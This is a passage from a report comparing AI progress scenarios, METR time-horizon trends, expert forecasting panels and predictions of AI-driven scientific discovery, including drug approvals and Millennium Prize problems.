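Metacognition here means checking one's own reasoning and knowing how confident to be. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in natural surroundings, which draws on all the other abilities. The levels are ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 may be much easier than the step from 4 to 5. For the same reason, an average of the nine scores would mean little.

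### The four scenarios

Each scenario has a historical parallel. Stalled progress would resemble that of passenger aircraft, which got faster until about 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. Slowing progress would resemble that of antibiotics, where researchers made the easy discoveries first. Continued progress would resemble the steady doubling of computer chips' power, and accelerating progress that of DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster as new methods arrived.

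The scenarios also give the length of task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For driving, the figure is how long the car can go without human help.

| Task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Using a computer for a set goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
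| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

### How the extrapolation works

The data come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time them. They then give an AI system the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time:

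chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, h was 137 minutes. The model reached 80% on 26-minute tasks, which makes k about 0.83. On this curve, its chance of success on an eight-hour task is 26%.

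METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long a system can work unattended. The tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. The people METR times have no background in the project, so an employee who knew it well would probably be faster.

Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. There are roughly 56 months to mid-2030, which is enough for eight doublings if progress continues at the same rate:

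137 minutes × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes ≈ 585 hours

The table's figure of 24 days comes from dividing 585 hours by 24, but people don't work around the clock. At eight hours a day, 585 hours is 73 working days, or nearly 15 weeks. That is much longer than the tasks in the scenario's description, which take a person roughly a month.

The other scenarios change the doubling time. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so between four and five fit into the period. The horizon then reaches about 57 hours, which is listed as "2 days" in the table but equals about seven working days. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. About 15 doublings would fit into the period and the horizon would reach around ten years, but Hobbs and colleagues cap it at one month because they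 doubt that the measure means much beyond that.

They call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", and the accelerating scenario's arrival date depends heavily on it. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if each took 3% less. With no acceleration, it could still arrive by 2037.

### Why robots matter so much for laboratories

Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence score lowest, or tie for lowest, in every main scenario. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this to too little good training data and to robots' difficulty with unfamiliar surroundings and long sequences of actions. Driving is the only real-world physical task in their extrapolation, and its horizon doubles every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold while the software horizon grows 256-fold.

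Two variants of the scenarios let thinking and physical work progress at different rates. "Simple Robots" starts from the slowing scenario but raises both robot scores from 2 to 3, so robots can carry out several steps in a row despite clutter or changing light. "Digital-Only AI" starts from the continuing scenario but lowers both robot scores from 3 to 2 and vision from 4 to 3, so its AI is better at thinking than the AI in "Simple Robots" but worse at physical work.

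In a hypothetical 100-day laboratory project, for example, scientists spend 30 days planning and analysing, 50 handling samples and 20 waiting for cells to grow.

| Case | Thinking | Handling | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 days | 50 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| Digital-Only AI, thinking ten times faster | 3 | 50 | 20 | 73 |
| Simple Robots, thinking twice as fast and handling five times as fast | 15 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
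| Digital-Only AI that also halves the number of experiments | 3 | 25 | 10 | 38 |

For the same set of experiments, the weaker AI with robots saves twice as much time as the stronger AI without them. But the stronger AI saves more time if it chooses experiments so well that it needs only half as many. How far AI can speed up laboratory work therefore depends on whether the main obstacle is choosing experiments or carrying them out, which varies by field. For example, a chemist choosing among 40 ingredients for a routine reaction mostly needs help choosing experiments, while a biologist who operates on mice mostly needs help carrying them out.

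A purpose-built laboratory can also do more than the general robot scores suggest. Even in the slowing scenario from Hobbs and colleagues, robots take on increasingly complex tasks in controlled settings such as laboratories. Broader physical skill would matter most when something unexpected happens, such as a jammed rack or a foaming sample.

Hobbs and colleagues do not estimate how much any of the scenarios would speed up discovery. Their interviewees expected specialised scientific models to become very capable within narrow areas, and expected slower progress in robotics and in open-ended work whose results are hard to check.

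### The UK scenarios

GO-Science published its scenarios in June 2026 so that government departments could test their policies against a common set of futures. It left out any new action by the UK government because a department can't test a policy against a future that already includes that policy.

GO-Science's method relies less on trends than the OECD paper does. For the first edition, GO-Science and more than 70 experts picked five important uncertainties and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026, GO-Science rewrote the scenarios and the evidence behind them. It also split one uncertainty in two, making six: capability, access to models, security, adoption, effects on jobs and international cooperation.

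The five scenarios share three levels of AI capability.

| AI progress | Scenarios | Research in 2030 | Robots in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | AI supports work on drugs and materials but struggles to produce new insights | Precise, repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories |
| Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | AI contributes several important insights in biotechnology, materials and energy | Some tasks in changing surroundings, but rarely outside industry |
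| Takes off | Take-Off | AI compresses decades of breakthroughs into years | Complex tasks in many industries |

GO-Science writes much more about research than Hobbs and colleagues do, and it recognises that some steps remain slow. Even in the Take-Off scenario, where AI helps to discover hundreds of drugs, clinical trials are still a bottleneck. But GO-Science doesn't say how it would count the breakthroughs, so "decades into years" is a description rather than an estimate.

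GO-Science also lists technology convergence among the uncertainties about AI's own capability. Neuroscience, for example, might suggest better designs for AI models, and quantum computing combined with AI might speed up the search for drugs and materials. None of the five scenarios depends on such convergence. GO-Science is more cautious about repeating past successes, noting that AlphaFold's approach will not transfer easily to sciences with far less data.

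None of the UK scenarios resembles Digital-Only AI, because in all of them robots improve whenever AI's thinking does. The two publications are also not fully independent, since both rely on METR's data and Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, advised GO-Science as an outside expert.

### What had happened by late 2026

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

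A working week is about 40 hours, longer than the OECD paper's formulas give for any scenario fifteen months after GPT-5: less than 5 hours if progress stalls, about 8 if it slows, 10 if it continues and 11 if it accelerates. Software horizons have therefore exceeded all four scenarios.

Some of the gap comes from changes in the tests. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. If the accelerating scenario started from the higher figure, it would give about 17 hours, still less than half of 40 hours.

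Time horizons for individual models are also very uncertain. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate of these horizons is easier to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, while the OECD's seven months means about threefold.

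However, the same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GO-Science reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months, but the first few of those doublings were easy. Growth since GPT-5 is not affected, because it started well above 30 minutes.

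These results rule out the plateau soon after 2025 that Hobbs and colleagues describe in their stalling scenario. A later plateau is still possible, and they note that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop. The slowing scenario looks less likely because software is already most of the way to that scenario's 2030 figure of 57 hours, with more than three years left. At the current pace, the horizon would pass 57 hours in early 2027 and the continuing scenario's 585 hours around the start of 2028.

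Slow Burn and Open Frontier are harder to rule out because GO-Science assumes that progress in them slows only after 2028. But they already seem to understate AI's research ability in one respect. They describe systems that struggle to produce new insights, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs that AI helped to find in 2026.

The picture still holds for work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task close to designing an experiment, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The OECD's interviewees had expected this split between checkable and open-ended work, and it is their most accurate prediction so far.

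There is also some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, the mechanism behind the two fastest scenarios. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. This is a serious reason to give more weight to acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

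All of these measurements concern work on computers, so they give no direct evidence about robots. Laboratory robots in 2026 still needed people to deal with unexpected faults. The closest match to late 2026 may therefore be an early arrival of the Digital-Only AI variant, rather than any of the main scenarios.

### Whether such a wide range can guide decisions

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that by 2030 AI could plausibly be anywhere from stalled at roughly its 2025 level to broadly superhuman. A critic could fairly say that this range is little help to a minister, since almost any budget would suit one of the scenarios.

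GO-Science says that scenarios are for testing plans. Suppose a ministry wants to build ten robotic laboratories. The laboratories could run only fixed procedures in the Digital-Only AI scenario, but could take on new kinds of experiment in the Simple Robots scenario, so the plan depends more on robots than on reasoning. The ministry could build one laboratory first and commit to the other nine only if its robots can handle unfamiliar samples without help by a set date. It can judge this safer than building all ten at once without knowing how likely each scenario is.

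Deciding whether the delay is worthwhile requires odds, as does choosing between a laboratory and training. The OECD's interviewees mostly expected something between slowing and continuing progress. Hobbs and colleagues could have published rough odds alongside the scenarios, with a warning about their uncertainty. Without odds, a reader may treat all four scenarios as equally likely, which the interviewees did not believe.

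The comparison with late 2026 also suggests that the OECD's range, though very wide for 2030, was too narrow for the near term. Its software paths for November 2026 ran only from about 5 to 11 hours, so a department that tested its plans against them would not have been ready for 40.

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and used only three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Progress in software supports that choice, but the two slower scenarios the department dropped were also the ones with the weakest robots. Nursing, surgery and much of medical research are physical work, so the department could also test its plans against a version of Digital-Only AI that combines powerful software with clumsy robots.

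## Expert surveys and numerical forecasts of AI-driven discovery

Expert surveys and numerical forecasts give the odds that a ministry needs when it chooses between projects, which official scenarios leave out. Their figures range from a 10–20% gain in scientists' productivity to a century of progress in a decade. Most of these forecasts are for dates years away, but one can already be compared with events. In 2026, AI helped solve two Millennium Prize problems, about a year after 277 experts had estimated the chance of such a result.

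### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people every month to track how their views change, and plans to continue for at least three years. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

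Only about 7% of the experts on the main recruitment lists took part. The institute therefore gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who joined less often, and this weighting left its main results unchanged. But weighting can correct only for traits the institute recorded, so it would not help if people excited about AI were keener to join.

Each panellist gives a probability for an event, or a lower, central and upper estimate for a quantity. The central estimate should be equally likely to prove too high or too low. The headline figure is usually the median of the panellists' central estimates.

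The institute pays prizes for accuracy and scores probabilities with the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 30%, but 0.25 by saying 10%.

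Even with a good scoring rule, readers can misinterpret a forecast if they misunderstand the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, autonomous researchers finish years of research in days, weeks or months. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23% if every expert were certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose "rapid", even though all of them would then expect most colleagues to choose something else. The institute later revised its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

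### What the panel expected of science

The institute ran its survey on science in August and September 2025. It received answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The table gives the experts' forecasts from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

| Forecast | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Physics papers that engage with AI, 2030 | 25% | 15–50% |
| Materials science papers that engage with AI, 2030 | 30% | 15–60% |
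| Medical papers that engage with AI, 2030 | 30% | 20–50% |
| AI-discovered share of recently approved drugs' US sales, 2030 | 5% | 2–10% |
| The same share, 2040 | 25% | 10–50% |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| The same, by the end of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| The same, by the end of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

The forecast for papers uses the keyword count by Duede and colleagues, in which about 3% of papers in these fields were AI-related in 2022. That share would have to grow by 33% a year to reach the experts' figure of 30% by 2030. Stanford HAI's count of AI-related papers in the natural sciences, which uses a different method, grew by 26% in 2025, so the experts' figure looks somewhat high.

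However, a low count in 2030 would be hard to interpret. Some panellists gave low forecasts because they expected AI to become so common that scientists would no longer mention it in their abstracts, just as they don't mention using a computer.

Drug discovery was one of the few subjects on which superforecasters were more optimistic than experts. Their median forecast was that AI-discovered drugs would account for 45% of sales in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public. Panellists with high forecasts pointed to these drugs' strong phase 1 results, while those with low forecasts replied that the advantage had disappeared by phase 2.

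The forecast also depends on the definition, under which a drug counts only if its developers made significant use of AI in a way that would probably not have been possible before 2023. Chemists had designed the two best-known candidates, rentosertib and zasocitinib, by then, so a strict judge could exclude both. Under that reading, even 5% by 2030 is ambitious, because drugs have taken an average of 10.5 years to get from phase 1 to approval.

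One very successful drug could still be enough. The sales figures the institute showed panellists imply that drugs approved within the previous two years earn roughly $35 billion a year in total, so a single AI-discovered drug with annual sales of $1.8 billion would account for 5%.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, largely by themselves, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. OpenAI has also produced a construction that covers part of a third problem, on Yang-Mills theory, but the rest remains open (MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*).

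The median expert had given such a result a 10% chance by the end of 2027. Judging by their figures, the experts seem to have expected AI to make little difference for several years, though this surprise alone does not show that they were badly calibrated. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. If that rate had continued, the chance of another solution would have been 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' first two medians, 10% and 20%, are almost the same as the first two of these figures.

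Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were also cautious. The site's question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) counts a solution only if an AI system works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result. The median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### How the question will resolve

The panel's forecast may still count as correct for 2027. The answer is yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. If the extent of AI's help is in question, five mathematicians from the field decide whether its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

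AI's contribution should pass that test, because the question allows for collaboration and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the solution as the work of mathematicians and AI models together.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's part is harder to satisfy. Under its *Millennium Prize Rules*, the institute considers a solution for a prize only if it was published in a suitable outlet at least two years ago and mathematicians generally accept it. In September the institute described Navier-Stokes as "apparently" settled, but in late November it still listed both that problem and the Riemann hypothesis as "active", according to MathWorld. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute also wants mathematicians to understand the Riemann proof, because a computer check alone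 does not meet its rules. Understanding a proof of 17 million lines could take years.

The question could resolve to yes before the end of 2027 if "apparently settled" counts as a credible report of a solution. It cannot if the prize rules apply in full, because even a paper published on the day of OpenAI's announcement would not complete the two-year wait until September 2028.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote the panel's main report, noticed this rule in advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves to no, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004, while the experts who gave a probability of 44.5% will score 0.20. Mayland would then score better on 2027, even though those experts came closer to predicting when AI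 would solve a problem.

### Which reasoning failed

Panellists had to explain their forecasts in writing, so we can see where they went wrong. Many who gave low forecasts relied on the slow record since 2000. That record came from people working without capable AI, so it was a poor guide once the method of finding proofs changed. Mayland lowered the base rate further because the problems were about 100 years old on average, but then gave more weight to AI's progress.

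In the Navier-Stokes work, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used language models to push methods already developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa much further. This was enough to solve a problem that had been open for almost 200 years. People who argued that current AI could not be creative enough had overlooked how much known techniques could achieve. One mathematician, for example, wrote that AI could use them to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy.

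Some panellists thought that success would require "entirely new architectures". Others expected better language models to be enough if they worked with people and with proof-checking software such as Lean. The Riemann proof supports the second view, since it combined all three. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes system is weaker evidence because outsiders cannot examine the design of the unreleased model it used.

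Panellists also disagreed about whom to believe. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press coverage later suggested it was Navier-Stokes. Optimists treated Hassabis's statement as strong evidence. One sceptic instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. A company other than Google DeepMind announced a solution to Navier-Stokes 15 months after the president's statement, two months later than Hassabis had suggested.

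The argument from the two-year rule has not failed, but it was about paperwork, so the 10% was not a measure of AI's mathematical ability.

### Other forecasts that events have tested

The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This miss looks worse than it was because the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

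Both superforecasters and specialists in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament also underestimated AI's progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

Forecasters have done better in some cases. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies Cybench, a test of hacking skills, as the exception among one-year forecasts. The median Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

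The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's updated views from spring 2026. Experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. If most panellists do agree by then, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% chances gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039.

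The same survey asked about METR's time horizons. For an 80% success rate, the median expert expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

By November, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours. If they succeed at tasks of that length 50% of the time, and their success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, they would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 7.5 hours. The experts' forecast for 2030 would then have nearly come true four years early. This comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tests.

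These misses all concern work done on computers, so they don't justify raising every forecast. None of the panel's drug forecasts has resolved yet, and those could easily turn out to be too optimistic because of trials.

### Epoch AI's trend method

Epoch AI bases its forecasts on trends rather than opinions. In a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, it extrapolates the growth in computing power to 2030 and examines whether shortages of money, data or electricity would stop that growth. It concludes that they probably would not, although a single training cluster could cost more than $100 billion. It then extrapolates AI's scores on existing tests to estimate which scientific tasks AI might handle by 2030.

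How test scores translate into productivity is much less certain. Epoch AI uses software engineering as a model because programmers adopted AI early. Of the seven studies it found, six reported that AI increased programmers' speed or output by 20–70%, and one, arguably the most careful, found that AI slowed them down by 20%. Epoch AI started from a 20% gain, allowed for other sciences being harder to automate, and estimated that AI assistants would eventually make scientists 10–20% more productive within tasks.

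A speedup "within tasks" means a smaller speedup for the whole project when those tasks are only part of the work. For example, if AI makes a biologist 15% faster at reading and analysis, and these take up 30% of a project, the whole project becomes only about 4% faster.

The method produced too cautious a forecast for mathematics. Epoch AI expected AI to help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones by 2030, but in 2026 AI both found central ideas for proofs and formalised them. A 10–20% gain also looks low for AI research, given METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

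The estimate is still plausible for laboratory science. Nobody seems to have measured the gain directly across many sciences, and the recent jump in papers did not extend to quantitative biology. Epoch AI predicted that few if any drugs approved by 2030 would have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. That prediction is also holding up, as the candidates closest to approval come from older methods.

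### The fast forecasts

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI could fit the next 50–100 years of biological progress into 5–10 years, about ten times the current pace. That period would begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works much faster than a person and can direct experiments. The essay suggests that this might come as early as 2026, though it could take much longer. In January 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, Amodei predicted AI that was better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the 5–10 years would end between 2032 and 2037.

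William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason that the number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas the amount of research AI can do could multiply every year as models improve and companies add computers. Once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate.

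Estimates by Bloom and colleagues can be used to calculate how much research effort a century's progress in a decade would require. Technology has grown by about 1.3% a year, so progress ten times as fast means about 13% a year. With ideas getting harder to find at the rate they estimate, research effort would have to grow by about 44% a year. AI could plausibly supply that growth, since the computing power used to train leading models has grown much faster. A shortage of ideas would therefore not rule out the forecast, which depends mainly on whether experiments, factories and trials can keep up.

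The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Every author considers it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They rely mainly on an estimate of how much AI has already sped up research at one company.

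This differs sharply from the panel's 20% by 2039. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the panel's version must be on sale and affordable, and most panellists must agree that it exists. Some probably comes from timing, because the panel answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Neither seems enough to explain a gap of more than a decade. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up its own development, while the panel's median forecast allows a much greater chance that this process will stall.

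### The case for slow diffusion

AI can become much more capable without changing a field quickly, because people still have to adopt it. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Mayland forecast that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert on the panel forecast 7.3%. Even after the software works, companies still have to build the cars and satisfy regulators in one city after another.

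Panellists made a similar argument about medicine. One wrote that although some drug companies have embraced AI, much of the industry adopts new techniques slowly, so the shift will probably take at least a decade. Epoch AI likewise expects AI's effects on society to lag well behind its abilities.

This is a good reason to doubt that laboratories will change as fast as AI's test scores improve, but not to expect slow progress in mathematics, where a researcher needs only a computer and access to a model. Even in medicine, a new company can build its laboratory around AI without waiting for older companies to change their habits, although its drugs still need the same trials.

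### Four methods applied to new drugs in 2035

None of these forecasters predicts how many new drugs the FDA will approve in 2035, but their assumptions imply rough estimates. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024.

| Method | Implied result for 2035 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count drugs now in trials | About 50 approvals, two of them involving AI | Trials take as long as they do today |
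| Interpolate the median expert | 11–15% of new drugs' sales come from AI-discovered drugs | The share rises steadily from 2030 to 2040 |
| Apply Epoch AI's 10–20% to every step | 55–60 approvals | Trials gain as much as desk work |
| Apply Amodei's tenfold pace | About 500 approvals | Powerful AI arrives by about 2027 and approvals keep up with biology |

The first row starts from the 117 "AI-enabled" treatments that IntuitionLabs reported. If 85% pass phase 1, 40% of those pass phase 2 and 58% of those pass phase 3, about 23 will succeed. Over ten years, that is roughly two a year, or 4–5% of approvals. The median expert's figure is higher, partly because new AI-discovered drugs will keep entering trials and a few of them could sell very well.

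The first two methods mainly describe AI's share, which could reach 100% without patients getting more drugs, since a company might use AI to design every molecule and still have the same number succeed. The other two methods describe the total, and the disagreement there is about trials. At today's average speed, a drug approved in mid-2035 would have entered phase 1 around the start of 2025, before any powerful AI could have designed it. Approvals would reach Amodei's rate by 2035 only if trials became much shorter or far more of the drugs already in them succeeded.

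### Whether AI can forecast science

AI systems might eventually make better forecasts than any of these groups, but in early 2026 they still trailed the best human forecasters on general events. *FutureEval Spring Results* compared the ten leading AI forecasters in a tournament with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions about subjects such as car deliveries and company listings, and found that the professionals did better.

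Some papers claim that AI already matches superforecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that these papers often test models on questions whose answers are already known. Traces of the answers may then appear in a model's training data or search results.

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that its panel expected AI to surpass top human forecasters within a few years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes this account, arguing that the full report's findings are very different. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it runs a business based on human superforecasters.

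*PreScience* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests forecasts of science directly. It uses about 100,000 AI papers from October 2023 to October 2025. Models receive the first year's papers and must forecast the second year's in four steps: who will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what they will contribute and how often others will cite the result.

The models did poorly at most of these tasks. Assuming that people would work with their previous co-authors was more accurate than using more complex methods, and no method reliably predicted first-time partnerships. When GPT-5 was given the team and the earlier papers, its predicted abstracts scored about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may do better.

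Ai2 also linked the four steps to simulate a year of research. Each invented paper differed from earlier work about as much as a real one, but the invented papers became increasingly similar to one another. This similarity arose when the model wrote the contributions, since the teams and earlier papers it started from were more varied than the real ones.

The test covers only research on AI, and it measures what scientists publish rather than how fast they make discoveries. Its most relevant result is that influential papers were the hardest to forecast, so a model could describe a typical year fairly well and still miss the few discoveries that change the pace of research.
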